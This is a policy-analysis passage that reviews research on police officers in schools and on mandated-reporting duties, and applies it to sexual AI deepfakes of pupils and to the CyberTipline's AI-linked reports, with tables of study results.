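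Officers also affect which offences are recorded, since a knife in a locker goes unrecorded until someone finds it. In a 2011 study of 470 schools, those that added armed officers recorded 29 percent more weapon and drug violations that year than those that did not. The difference may be because more pupils were carrying weapons and drugs or because more adults were looking for them.

Harsher punishment can raise the number of recorded offences even if pupils offend no more than before and nobody looks harder for offences. In the Californian data that Crosse and colleagues used, schools logged most pupils' offences only if the pupil was out of normal lessons for a day or more as a result. If a head who used to give detentions for cannabis starts giving suspensions once an officer arrives, the school's recorded drug offences will rise even though its pupils are carrying no more cannabis. For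 pupils with special needs, schools had to log offences after any disciplinary action. Recorded weapon and drug offences rose clearly only among the other pupils, as one would expect if part of the rise came from harsher punishment, although the smaller number of pupils with special needs may also have hidden an effect.

### A comparison built on grant scores

The strongest study, *The Thin Blue Line in Schools* (Sorensen, Avila-Acosta and colleagues, 2023), avoids the first of these problems by using the rules of a federal grant programme. It compares police agencies that applied to the US Department of Justice for money to put officers in schools. Between 2015 and 2017, the department made 104 three-year awards from 791 eligible applicants. It scored each application on the agency's commitment to community policing (50 percent), local crime (30 percent) and financial need (20 percent),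 with some bonus points. After setting aside a minimum for each state and splitting the rest between large and small agencies, it funded agencies from the top score down, so each group of competing agencies had a cutoff score.

An agency that missed the funding cutoff by a point is probably much like one that cleared it by a point, so comparing the schools on either side is close to assigning officers at random. This is called a regression discontinuity design. The researchers obtained the applications through a freedom of information request to find out which schools each agency meant to serve. Their main analysis covers 3,005 schools whose agencies scored within 15 points of a cutoff.

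Their version of the design is "fuzzy", because clearing the cutoff made an officer more likely without guaranteeing one. Several schools might share an officer, and some schools below the line had one anyway. On average, schools just above the cutoff had about 0.25 more full-time officers than schools just below it. To get the effect of a whole officer, the researchers in essence scale up the difference in outcomes:

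effect of one officer = jump in the outcome at the cutoff ÷ jump in officers at the cutoff

Schools just above the line suspended about 0.57 more pupils per 100. Dividing by 0.25 gives roughly 2.3 more per 100 for each full-time officer, and the full statistical model gives 2.4. The table shows the main results with few controls and with many. The larger set includes the school's own 2014 discipline figures where they existed.

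| Outcome, per 100 pupils | Average | Change per officer, few controls | Change per officer, full controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-related offences | 0.03 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Other violent offences | 1.94 | no clear change | −0.57 |
| Pupils suspended out of school | 3.91 | +3.03 | +2.41 |
| Pupils expelled | 0.16 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Pupils referred to police or arrested | 0.40 | no clear change | +0.21 |

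Based on the figures with full controls, a school of 1,000 pupils with an officer would have about six fewer violent incidents a year, mostly fights and threats. It would also have 24 more pupils suspended, one or two more expelled, and two more referred to the police or arrested. In absolute numbers, the officer changes the school's informal handling, which includes suspension, far more than its formal handling, so counting only arrests would miss most of the effect.

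The rise in suspensions is the firmest of these findings. It appears in every version of the main analysis, at between 35 and 80 percent of the average rate, although in one version it falls just short of statistical significance. The fall in violence is less certain, because it appears only with full controls and it disappeared or became an increase when the researchers transformed the incident counts differently. Once they had an officer, more schools reported at least one violent incident, which looks like better detection, but schools with many incidents reported fewer, which looks like prevention. The study could not separate the two effects.

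Gun incidents are so rare that a few schools can change the estimate. Sorensen and colleagues interpret the rise as officers finding or reporting more guns, though they could not rule out that officers provoke trouble. They found no evidence that officers prevent gun incidents.

Two checks support the design. In 2014, before any of the grants, schools above and below the cutoff looked similar apart from a weak difference in absence. The awards also did not change how many counsellors, teachers or security guards schools employed, so changes in their numbers cannot explain the results. But the estimates apply to schools that gained an officer because of a grant, and an unusually large share of those are primary schools. The grants also required officers to complete a basic course in school policing, so officers with less training might do worse.

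The fall in violence came mainly from elementary schools, while suspensions, expulsions and arrests rose most in high schools. The best-documented sexual deepfake cases come from middle and high schools, where pupils are old enough to have phones and the apps. An officer hired because of those cases would probably work in schools where the measured benefit is smallest.

### Where other studies agree and conflict

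Researchers agree most about how school police affect punishment. In a 2019 study that Sorensen and colleagues summarise, Weisburst followed Texas pupils from the seventh to the twelfth grade between 1998 and 2008, when some districts received federal grants for school officers and others did not. Middle schools in funded districts disciplined more pupils, particularly for low-level offences. Pupils from those schools were 2.5 percent less likely to graduate from high school and 4 percent less likely to enrol in college. Weisburst knew which districts received money but not which schools received officers, so the effect in a school that gained an officer may be larger.

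Crosse and colleagues measured officers' time directly. They compared 33 Californian middle and high schools, where officers' weekly hours rose from about 13 to 20, with 72 similar schools that stayed at about 11. Over the next 11 months, removals of pupils from class fell in both groups, but by much less where officers had gained hours. The researchers found no sign that the extra hours reduced crime.

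A 2021 study by Sorensen, Shen and Bushway followed middle schools in North Carolina from 2005 to 2009 and compared each school when it had an officer with the same school when it did not. Serious violence fell when a school gained an officer. Pupils who had committed a recorded offence became more likely to face a long suspension, expulsion or transfer to an alternative school, and more likely to be referred to the police. Drug, alcohol and weapon offences did not change. That casts doubt on earlier studies that linked officers to more of these offences, because those studies compared different schools, and schools with drug problems may have been more likely to get officers.

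The evidence on crime conflicts. The two studies by Sorensen's teams found less violence, while Crosse and colleagues found no reduction in crime. A 2018 study by Anderson found that extra state money for officers in North Carolina did not further reduce the 16 kinds of serious offence that schools had to report. Owens's results help explain the conflict. School administrators in areas that won grants reported less crime in their schools, but police there learned of more of it and made more arrests, mostly of children under 15. Both can happen because school officials did not report about 63 percent of school crimes to the police, by the figures Owens cites. If an officer reduces the number of fights but hears about a larger share of them, police may record more fights even though the school has become safer.

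*School Resource Officers and the Criminalization of Student Behavior* (Theriot, 2009) provides the clearest contrary evidence on arrests. Theriot compared 13 schools that had an officer with 15 in the same district that did not. After controlling for poverty, he found no increase in total arrests and fewer arrests for assault and weapons. This is a good reason not to assume that officers always increase arrests, but 28 schools in one district are too few to establish a national pattern.

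GAO's *Differences in Student Arrest Rates Widen* (2024) covers far more schools. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, matched schools that had police at least weekly with similar schools that did not. It estimated that arrest rates were 2.18 times as high where police were present, with a margin of error from 1.47 to 3.23, and that referrals to police were 1.37 times as high. GAO adjusted for gang activity, disorder, location and other factors, but matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, and GAO does not claim that police caused the gap. But its referral estimate falls within the 10 to 50 percent increase in referrals and arrests that Sorensen and colleagues estimated from the grant cutoffs.

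*School-based law enforcement strategies to reduce crime* (Fisher, Petrosino and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. According to WestEd (2023), the research organisation where several of the reviewers work, it covered 32 evaluations and linked police in schools to more crime and behaviour problems. Pupils tended to feel safer with police around, though very little data supports that, and the reviewers found no other benefit. The result on crime deserves less weight than the grant-cutoff study because it pools older evaluations, many of which could not show whether police presence increased recorded crime or schools with more crime were more likely to be given police.

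### How an officer raises suspensions without imposing them

School police officers have no power to suspend pupils. Administrators make these decisions, and official guidance tells officers to keep out of routine discipline. Officers can still influence these decisions by telling administrators about incidents no teacher saw. They can also tell administrators that they will arrest a pupil if the school does nothing. Criminologists call this third-party policing because the police get someone else to impose the penalty. Administrators may also take a shoving match more seriously once an officer has written it down.

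Sorensen, Shen and Bushway found no strong evidence in North Carolina that heads suspend pupils to keep them out of court. Crosse and colleagues interviewed staff at ten schools where recorded offences had risen after officers arrived. The interviews suggested that closer surveillance and harsher responses were at least part of the reason. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, but the answer affects what an officer's job description should say. The school should narrow what the officer looks for if suspensions rise because more offences are detected, and keep the officer out of the room when the head decides if they rise because the head feels pressure to be harsher.

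Most pupils who enter the juvenile justice system over something they did at school are not referred by a school resource officer (SRO). Sorensen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by May and colleagues for this finding, and note that school officials, parents and other members of the public can all refer a child directly. A school that removes its officer therefore leaves open the routes through which most of these pupils are referred.

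An officer may still influence referrals that someone else makes. Owens argues that having police in the building makes it easier for staff to involve them, so staff do it for less serious behaviour, much as police radio cars led people to call about barking dogs. An arrest can also take little effort. Officers in three districts told GAO that most of their arrests were "paper arrests", in which they filled in the forms at school and the pupil went back to class or home with a parent. *To Report or Not to Report* (Heise and Nance, 2021) compared incidents that schools reported with incidents that they could have reported but did not, and found that schools with more police were more likely to report.

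### More officers and fewer reports

In the United States, reports fell as more schools had police, although more reports would be expected if officers encouraged reporting. Nance and Heise's *Law Enforcement Officers, Students, and the School-to-Prison Pipeline* analysed three rounds of a national survey of school administrators.

| | 2009–10 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with regular police contact | 36% | 50% | 54% |
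| Incidents reported to police per 100 pupils, all schools | 1.12 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| The same, schools with police | 1.96 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| The same, schools without police | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Schools with police reported about three times as many incidents per pupil as schools without, in both 2009–10 and 2017–18. Much of that gap arises because schools with police are larger and more often secondary schools. After adjusting for these differences, Nance and Heise found that the odds of reporting were about 1.5 times as high with police in 2009–10 and 1.9 times as high in 2017–18. The link between police and reporting therefore persisted even as reporting fell in both groups of schools.

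Recorded incidents fell by about 30 percent over the period and reports to police fell by 38 percent, so the drop in incidents could account for most of the decline in reports. Among schools with police, the share of elementary schools, which report far less, also grew from 35 to 47 percent, and that alone would have lowered the group's average. This shift cannot be the whole explanation, because reporting also halved in schools without police, where the share of elementary schools hardly changed.

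Nance and Heise suggest several other reasons for the decline in referrals. Some heads may have learned how a police record harms a child and turned to other kinds of discipline, and some districts may have signed agreements that kept minor matters away from officers. Federal law also began to require districts to publish their referrals, which gives heads who worry about their school's reputation a reason to make fewer referrals or to leave them out of the figures. Nance and Heise think that some schools broke the law by leaving them out. To the extent that they are right, the decline reflects unreported referrals rather than fewer referrals.

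The trend matters to a designer because it means other pressures can push a school's referrals down even while an officer remains on site. But publishing the referral numbers is a risky way to apply such pressure unless somebody checks them against police records.

### Who gets punished

The extra punishment falls more heavily on Black pupils, boys and pupils with disabilities. Sorensen and colleagues estimated that one more full-time officer led to 5.2 more suspended pupils per 100 Black pupils and 2.7 more per 100 White pupils. The increase was 3.9 per 100 boys compared with 1.1 per 100 girls, and 5.8 per 100 pupils with disabilities compared with 2.2 per 100 pupils without. Expulsions rose by 0.56 per 100 Black pupils and 0.17 per 100 White pupils. Referrals and arrests rose by 0.76 per 100 Black pupils and 0.31 per 100 White pupils, but the estimates are too noisy to be sure of that difference.

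Officers in schools led to more additional suspensions per 100 pupils among Black pupils than among White pupils, although the percentage increase was larger for White pupils. Schools in the study suspended about 9.0 of every 100 Black pupils and 3.8 of every 100 White pupils, and suspensions rose by about 58 percent and 72 percent of those averages, respectively. On this evidence, officers seem to increase punishment without making the existing racial disparity proportionally larger. Even an officer who treated every pupil alike could therefore widen the racial gap in how many children miss weeks of school.

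Other studies found less even effects across racial groups. Weisburst found that the grants increased suspensions and expulsions 50 percent more for Black pupils than for White pupils. In California schools that gained officer hours, recorded offences and removals from class tended to rise for Black and Hispanic pupils but fell for White pupils. Owens, however, found no sign that the grants had worse effects in areas with larger non-white populations, though the data covered few big cities.

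GAO's national figures show that arrest rates differ widely between groups of pupils, regardless of how much officers contribute to the differences. In 2017–18, boys were arrested at about twice the rate of girls, and pupils with a formal special education plan at more than twice the rate of pupils without disabilities. Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander pupils made up 17 percent of enrolment and about 34 percent of those arrested. New York and Chicago, two of the largest districts, did not supply complete arrest data.

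Nance and Heise found that schools with a larger share of non-white pupils did not generally report more incidents to police. This does not contradict the other findings, because the survey they used did not record which pupils a school reported. A school could report mostly its Black pupils and still have an average reporting rate. They also argue that bias can affect decisions more when an adult has to characterise behaviour, as with "defiance", than when a pupil is found with drugs.

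### Duties and written agreements

There is poor evidence that schools can avoid these problems, as many hope to, by choosing officers who teach classes and mentor pupils as well as enforcing the law. *The Roles of Police Officers in Schools* (Devlin, 2015) tracked about 475 schools through national surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2008. The hypothesis was that the mixed role would lead to less recording and reporting of crime than pure law enforcement. Schools whose officers also taught or mentored recorded and reported more crime than schools without police, while schools whose officers only enforced the law did not. Perhaps pupils tell more to an officer they like, in which case the extra reports may include serious harm that used to stay hidden as well as trivial incidents.

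Crosse and colleagues also tested whether officers' hours or the way they divided their time made a difference. They found none, but with so few schools they could easily have missed a modest difference.

There is slightly better support for keeping officers out of discipline altogether. Among schools with police, GAO found that 36 percent of those that used officers for discipline reported an arrest in 2017–18, compared with 21 percent of those that did not. This is a simple comparison, and schools with more disorder may be more likely to ask officers for help. But it fits with the idea that officers who handle classroom trouble will sometimes treat it as a police matter.

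Schools and police usually set out an officer's duties in a written agreement. All the Californian agencies that won grants had one, but only 13 percent of the agreements covered arrests on school grounds, and only a third covered when to report offences to the police or how to respond to pupils' misconduct. Because so few agreements cover these decisions, researchers can hardly tell whether a good agreement works.

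An agreement also has to bind the teachers. In all three districts that GAO visited, administrators and police said that discipline was not the officers' job. Yet officers at two of the six schools said staff had asked them to step in on disciplinary matters and that they had declined. One district had a workable rule for fights that left less to individual discretion. The school handled a fight if both pupils had started it and nobody was hurt, and administrators called the school police if one pupil was the aggressor or somebody was injured.

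### Applying this to AI-enabled harm

These studies cover fights, drugs and weapons, and nearly all their data predate the arrival of AI image tools on pupils' phones. Applying their findings to sexual deepfakes is therefore an inference, and some findings should carry over better than others.

The benefit of having an officer on the spot probably carries over least well to AI-enabled harm. An officer can walk towards a fight, but cannot see a picture on Snapchat unless the school also sends the officer alerts from monitoring software. In Louisiana the breakthrough came from warrants, which a detective at the police station can apply for just as well, so a school can have access to police powers without an officer on site.

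The effect on reporting probably extends to deepfakes. The teachers in Wei and colleagues' study who had an officer at their school would take a deepfake to that officer, and the school may then find it hard to take the case back. Police involvement is welcome if a boy has made nude pictures of several classmates, but less so if he has put a teacher's face on a dancing cat. Having an officer at the school is likely to bring more of both kinds of case to the police.

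More suspensions also seem likely, and they would probably reflect existing inequalities. Even when nobody disputes that the picture exists, adults still have to decide what to call it, and Nance and Heise expect bias to enter that kind of judgement.

The best argument for an on-site officer is that victims of sexual deepfakes often stay silent. A girl who knows the officer by name might report a picture that she would not mention to a stranger at a police station. Owens found that police in areas with grants also heard about more drug offences away from school. Staff relabelling classroom misbehaviour would not easily explain that increase, which suggests that some people had become more willing to talk to the police. A trusted counsellor with a direct line to a detective might work as well, with less risk to everyone else in the school, but these studies did not compare the two.

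On balance, AI-enabled harm is a weak reason for a school to bring in an officer. The rise in suspensions would affect the whole school every year, while deepfake cases may come up rarely and need skills that a school-based officer may not have. A named detective and an agreed way to get data preserved quickly would provide most of what a school without an officer lacks. This arrangement depends on the head calling promptly, which parents in Council Rock said did not happen there. A firm rule about calling would address that without the expense of an officer.

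A school that already has an officer can narrow the officer's role instead of ending it. The agreement should specify who decides on a referral and keep the officer out of meetings about school punishment. The school should also count both suspensions and referrals by race, sex and disability, because most of the measured effect of having an officer is on suspensions.

Evidence about school resource officers (SROs) supports even weaker inferences about AI companies and online platforms. Their nearest equivalent to an SRO is an in-house investigator or police liaison, who has no power of arrest and never meets the users. Two of the mechanisms could still operate. Staff may refer more cases to the police when a colleague handles the referrals, and they may punish more users themselves once someone with a police outlook is reading the files. Account bans are the equivalent of school suspensions,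 so a company that appoints a liaison should compare both its bans and its police reports before and after the appointment.

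## Deciding who must report, and to which hotline

School heads who have no officer on site must still decide when to call someone outside the school. American state laws partly make that decision for them by naming certain people, including teachers and doctors, as mandated reporters, who must report suspected child abuse. The lists keep growing. In 2026, California added talent agents, managers and coaches who work with minors, according to National Law Review's *New Mandated Reporter Requirements for the Entertainment Industry in California* (2026), and a mandated reporter there who fails to report may be guilty of a misdemeanour. Reporters who raise a false alarm in good faith risk very little, because states must give them legal immunity to qualify for federal child-protection grants.

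These unequal risks lower the referral threshold, which is how serious or certain a case must be before someone passes it on. Suppose a teacher expects that wrongly keeping quiet would be 50 times as bad for them as making a needless report. The teacher is then safest reporting whenever the chance of real abuse seems above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A family facing a needless investigation would want a much higher threshold, but the family doesn't make the decision.

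Real reporters are less calculating than this. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared paediatricians in the United States, where the law requires them to report, with 1,581 in Germany, where it does not. The researchers concluded that inconsistency in each doctor's judgement affected reporting more than legislation did. Such surveys record what doctors say they would do, so a better test is how actual reporting changes when a law changes.

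### What wider duties did in child protection

About 18 American states require every adult, not only professionals, to report suspected abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared these states with the rest, using records of 204,414 children reported as possible victims of physical abuse in 2013. It examined both total reports and confirmed reports, in which investigators found enough evidence of abuse. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, universal duties were not associated with better identification of children at risk. The comparison covers a single year, and the two groups of states may differ in other ways. It also tests only the extension of the duty to all adults, so it is not evidence against requiring teachers to report.

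Child Trends, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about neglect using national data for 2019. It measured accuracy by the share of reports that investigators confirmed, and found that reporting mandates did not raise that share overall. But a law could lower the share and still help identify more abused children, so the number of confirmed cases matters too.

Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach at Penn State University, abused boys for years while people around him failed to act. After his conviction, Pennsylvania legislators passed about two dozen child-protection laws, most of which took effect at the end of 2014. The laws required more people to report suspected abuse, raised the penalties for failing to report it and widened the definition of abuse. According to the state's annual figures, reports of suspected abuse then rose by 39 percent in a year and confirmed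 cases by 26 percent.

Western Australia made a narrower change in 2009, when it first required doctors, nurses, teachers and police to report suspected sexual abuse. Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016) found that reports from these professionals almost quadrupled and confirmed cases doubled.

| | Reports a year, before | Reports a year, after | Confirmed, before | Confirmed, after | Extra confirmed cases per 100 extra reports |
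|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2014 and 2015 | 29,273 | 40,590 | 3,340 | 4,203 | 8 |
| Western Australia, averages before and after the 2009 law | 662 | 2,448 | 160 | 327 | 9 |

In both places, investigators confirmed a smaller share of the extra reports than of the old ones. Before the change, they had confirmed about 11 of every 100 reports in Pennsylvania and about 24 in Western Australia. But Western Australia found twice as many sexually abused children, a large benefit. Pennsylvania's gain is harder to credit to the reporting duty, because a wider definition of abuse would have raised the number of confirmed cases even without any extra reports.

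A 2022 investigation by NBC News and ProPublica covered a longer period in Pennsylvania. In the first five years of the new laws, agencies investigated nearly 200,000 children as possible victims and dismissed the allegations for roughly nine in ten. Investigations of possible sexual abuse rose by 42 percent compared with the previous five years, but confirmed cases did not increase. Some unconfirmed reports may be true, because investigators often cannot prove what a child has described. But an unconfirmed report can still lead to a stranger inspecting a family's home and questioning the children.

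The contrast suggests that a reporting duty does the most good when it is new and covers people who see many children, because staff then report strong suspicions they had kept to themselves. Widening an existing duty mostly adds cases that people had thought too doubtful to report. Two places are too few to establish this, and they differ in many ways besides their laws, but the contrast is a reason to expect more from a clear duty to report sexual deepfakes than from a longer list of people who must report them.

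### "What was she supposed to report?"

A case at Issaquah High School, near Seattle, shows what can happen when nobody is sure whether there is a duty to report. Valley Record's *Schools navigate the new world of explicit AI-generated images* (2024) describes the case using a police report. Staff heard on Wednesday 18 October 2023 that a fourteen-year-old boy had made nude pictures of classmates. The assistant principal interviewed him the next day, and he admitted making some of them. The school contacted some parents but kept the inquiry internal, so the police first heard about the pictures from a parent on Friday.

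When a detective called on Monday and asked why the school had not reported the matter, the assistant principal asked what she was supposed to report. She said the police would need a search warrant to see the school's documents. The detective told her that she was a mandated reporter. She reported the case to child protection on Tuesday, six days after staff learned of it. The district later disagreed with the detective, citing its lawyers' advice that it did not have to report fake images to the police.

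The district's own procedure told staff that they need not verify abuse before reporting it, and encouraged them to ask child protection if they were unsure. So the district had a usable rule about how certain staff needed to be, but no agreement on whether a fake picture was abuse. According to the police report that 404 Media obtained, the school also put a staff member who was the subject of one of the fake images in charge of the internal inquiry. An outside investigator would at least have avoided that conflict of interest.

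According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024), one of the two boys in the Lancaster case apparently posted a picture to the wrong chat room in November 2023, and somebody reported it to Safe2Say, Pennsylvania's anonymous tip line for school safety. The tip reached the school as intended, but the school never told the police, and parents reported the case to them the following May.

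Lancaster's district attorney, Heather Adams, announced that no one at the school would face charges, because Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse exempted "child-on-child harm". On this view, the school had broken no reporting law. But the narrow legal duty gave its leaders little protection once the number of victims was known. The school's head and board president both resigned in November 2024, and families are still suing the school. Their federal suit also targets several unnamed AI companies, according to Varona (2026), in *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

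The formal process was hard on the girls as well. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that victims told the judge they had to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. The judge gave each boy probation and 60 hours of community service, ordered restitution, and said each case could be expunged after two years if the boy stayed out of trouble. Even this very large case did not lead to the prison sentences that a head might expect from a report.

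### Why a nudified photograph fits abuse laws badly

Most states' reporting laws define sexual abuse to include using a child to produce CSAM. Pfefferkorn points out that a boy who runs a girl's yearbook photograph through a nudify app has not involved her in making the image. Lawyers can argue that the image is CSAM and also that nobody used a child to produce it, which is roughly the disagreement between the detective and the district's lawyers in Issaquah.

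Legislators also wrote child-protection law mainly to cover harm by parents and carers, which creates a difficulty when the offender is another child. Pennsylvania's law covered harm by one child to another only if it was on a list of serious sexual offences, and making a fake nude was not on the list. Mission Kids (2025), a centre that supports abused children, testified to Pennsylvania's Senate that the law also applied only if there was a real, identifiable child. That left out wholly invented children, though it would not have excluded the Lancaster girls, whose faces were recognisable.

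Pennsylvania's House Bill 2474, which the governor signed in late October 2026, requires mandated reporters to report all CSAM they become aware of, including material a minor has made, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). Reports go to ChildLine, the state's child-abuse hotline, and the Department of Human Services must forward them to the police. According to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026), the law takes effect 90 days after signing, which means late January 2027.

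Pennsylvania General Assembly's *SB1050* (2025), an earlier Senate bill, parts of which went into the final law, shows how wide such a duty can be. It required a mandated reporter to act on "reasonable cause to suspect the existence" of real or AI-made CSAM. A teacher who overheard two pupils talking about a picture might meet that standard without seeing the picture or knowing who was in it.

Supporters had good reasons for wanting early reports. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania bill seeks to close ‘loophole’ for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials* (2025) quotes one telling legislators that a single referral can lead investigators to devices, online networks and offenders. Supporters also had two local scandals in mind, one in Lancaster and one in Bucks County, where Council Rock is. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA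 House* overstates the Bucks County case by saying that neither was reported to the police. According to the parents, Council Rock's school did call the police, five days late.

The bill's sponsor, Nikki Rivera, said it would leave people who must report with "no guesswork" about whether the child meant to do it or whether the image was real. It makes sense to remove those questions, because a teacher is badly placed to answer either. But the teacher still has to guess whether a picture is sexual enough to require a report. A teacher who heard next spring about videos like the ones parents described in Radnor would probably report them to be safe.

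This certainty means that a Pennsylvania teacher who learns of a sexual deepfake of a pupil will no longer be able to deal with it just by talking to the boy who made it and his parents. That is easier to defend when there are 59 victims than when a twelve-year-old has made one picture, shown it to one friend and deleted it. Teachers there effectively lose the discretion that Alan, the British principal who dealt with several incidents himself, used case by case.

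Other states have changed different parts of the law. Washington widened its criminal law in 2024 to cover fabricated sexual images of minors, but Valley Record noted that the reporting duty remained unclear. California's SB 848 broadened the group of school workers who must report, either to the police or to a county welfare or probation department, according to AALRR's *SB 848 Amends and Expands Mandated Reporter Definition and Training Requirements*. Illinois passed a law on AI-assisted cyberbullying that gives districts clearer language for their policies. Capitol News Illinois reports that it does not alter the state's criminal statutes on sexual images, so schools can call the behaviour cyberbullying without automatically making it a police matter. Pfefferkorn recommends that states both define deepfake nudes as bullying and clarify the reporting duty.

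### The CyberTipline and the million reports from Amazon

US platforms must report CSAM to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it, but the law does not require them to search for it. Staff at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the charity that runs the hotline, try to work out where the offence happened and pass the report to police there. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined, by up to $1 million for a repeated failure, but it faces little risk from reporting too much.

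Congress extended this duty in 2024 to the enticement of children online and to child sex trafficking. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that reports of enticement rose by 158 percent in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323 percent. NCMEC thinks the new totals are closer to the true amount of trafficking. That is plausible, but much of the increase came from companies reporting what they had not previously been required to report, so it can't show how fast the crimes are growing.

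Hotline reports linked to generative AI rose even faster, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The count for the first half of 2025 was 440,000 by NCMEC's figures and 485,000 in The New York Times. When it came out, many people took it as a measure of how much abuse material users were making with AI.

Most of those reports came from Amazon's checks of its AI training data and did not involve AI-made pictures. Amazon had compared the data, collected largely from the public web, against a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of files that analysts had already identified as CSAM. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, Amazon sent 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025, all of them matches to known material. On the higher count, that was nearly 80 percent of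 the hotline's "generative AI" reports. Amazon and its subsidiaries had made 64,195 reports of every kind in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026).

NCMEC's breakdown for the whole of 2025 shows what the AI label covered.

| AI-linked reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | over 1,100,000 |
| CSAM other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
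| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
| Users trying to make CSAM by uploading a file with a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | over 133,000 |

Reports of people making or possessing AI-made CSAM, which is what most readers of the headlines had in mind, make up about half of one percent of the total. Even so, the problem grew. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is between 330,000 and 400,000, depending on rounding, which is five or six times the 2024 figure.

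Police could not act on Amazon's 1.1 million reports because the reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Fallon McNulty, the director of NCMEC's hotline, calling them "inactionable" and saying that other companies' AI-related reports included details the police could use. The firmest count of potentially useful reports is the roughly 182,000 that involved someone possessing, making or trying to make AI CSAM. NCMEC's figures don't show how many of those led to an investigation.

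Part of the confusion came from the CyberTipline's reporting form, which has let companies flag a file as AI-generated since October 2023. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, argues that the single AI checkbox was so ambiguous that a known photograph found in a training set looked the same as a newly made fake. Companies also flagged far too few individual files. By the end of 2025 they had marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-made, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000. Reports made on the form therefore greatly overstated AI's role in one set of cases and missed most of the AI-made files in others. Separate boxes for a generated image, an altered image, an attempted prompt and a training-data match would have prevented much of this at almost no cost.

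Amazon told reporters that it deliberately over-reports to avoid missing anything, according to NewsX. Its incentives were like the teacher's. Amazon would have looked much worse for failing to report a real picture than for sending a useless report, and NCMEC and the police, not Amazon, had to sort through the results.

The hotline's difficulties predate the AI boom. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed people at platforms, at NCMEC and in the police. Officers said they had too many reports and could not tell which to open first. Two reports might look alike even though one would lead to a man abusing a child and the other to someone who had shared an old picture as a tasteless joke. If nobody at the platform had looked at a file, officers might need a warrant to open it. Estimates of the share of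 reports that led to an arrest in the United States ranged from about 5 to 8 percent.

Complaints have continued since. In early 2026, a New Mexico investigator testified in the state's lawsuit against Meta that many of the tips police received from the company were "junk". NCMEC assessed that more than 10 percent of companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough information to establish where the offence had happened. It named a dozen companies with this problem in more than half their reports, including Amazon AI Services, X.AI and the chatbot company Character Technologies.

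Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million as containing enough information for police to act on and more than 4.5 million as informational only. Those figures add up to more than the total, so they give only a rough idea of the reports' quality. Staff marked about 53,000 reports as urgent, or one in 400. A hotline that receives this many reports depends on sorting them, and each report with no useful information slows the sorting.

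Feedback to companies may improve their reports. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it says that reports from Amazon, X.AI and the dating app Grindr improved significantly in the first months of 2026. Press attention may have mattered as much as the private notices. There is no full count for 2026 yet, but if Amazon files fewer reports, that year's total could suggest a decline in AI abuse when only the reporting had improved.

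### Germany removes prosecutors' discretion, then restores it

A broad reporting duty does less damage if prosecutors can drop weak cases. Germany removed much of that protection in July 2021, when legislators raised the minimum sentence for distributing or possessing CSAM to one year in prison. Under German law, a one-year minimum puts an offence in the most serious class. Prosecutors may drop minor cases outside that class, sometimes in return for a payment or another condition, but they cannot do so for offences within it, however trivial the adult suspect's part.

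The new rule caught many people legislators had not meant to target. Parents who found a sexual picture in a class chat forwarded it to warn other parents, and so distributed CSAM. In Rhineland-Palatinate, prosecutors charged a teacher who had obtained an intimate video of a pupil to alert the girl's mother. Juvenile law gave prosecutors more discretion with suspects under eighteen, so a well-meaning adult could face more rigid treatment than a boy who had shared the picture for fun.

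Prosecutors and judges asked legislators to restore their discretion. In June 2024 legislators cut the minimum sentence to six months for distribution and three months for possession, but kept the higher maximum sentences. Both minimums are still higher than before 2021, when possession could be punished with a fine, but prosecutors can again drop a case that doesn't deserve a trial.

The German episode shows how a rigid rule can create legal risk for the adults a response system relies on. A teacher who copies a deepfake as evidence may commit an offence while trying to help, and the risk is greater where nobody has the power to excuse the copying. Because the episode concerns sentencing, it provides no direct evidence about how many people report.

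### Writing the duty

On present evidence, a duty to report sexual deepfakes should cover only the people who are likely to hear about them, including teachers, coaches and school counsellors. Ho and colleagues' results give no reason to extend it to every adult. There is a case for exempting one trusted person, because some girls will not speak to anyone if they know it means a police report. Many American universities do this by naming staff who can keep what a student tells them confidential. In most states, though, counsellors are already mandated reporters, so a school could not exempt one without a change in the law.

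The trigger for a report needs the most care. It should explicitly cover AI-altered sexual images of real children, whatever the offender's age, which would have quickly settled the argument in Issaquah. It should also make clear that staff don't need to find the image before reporting and must not copy or forward it. "Reasonable cause to suspect the existence" of an image is probably too loose a standard for a school, because rumours about pictures are common there. A better minimum would be a credible account from someone who has seen the image or from the girl it depicts.

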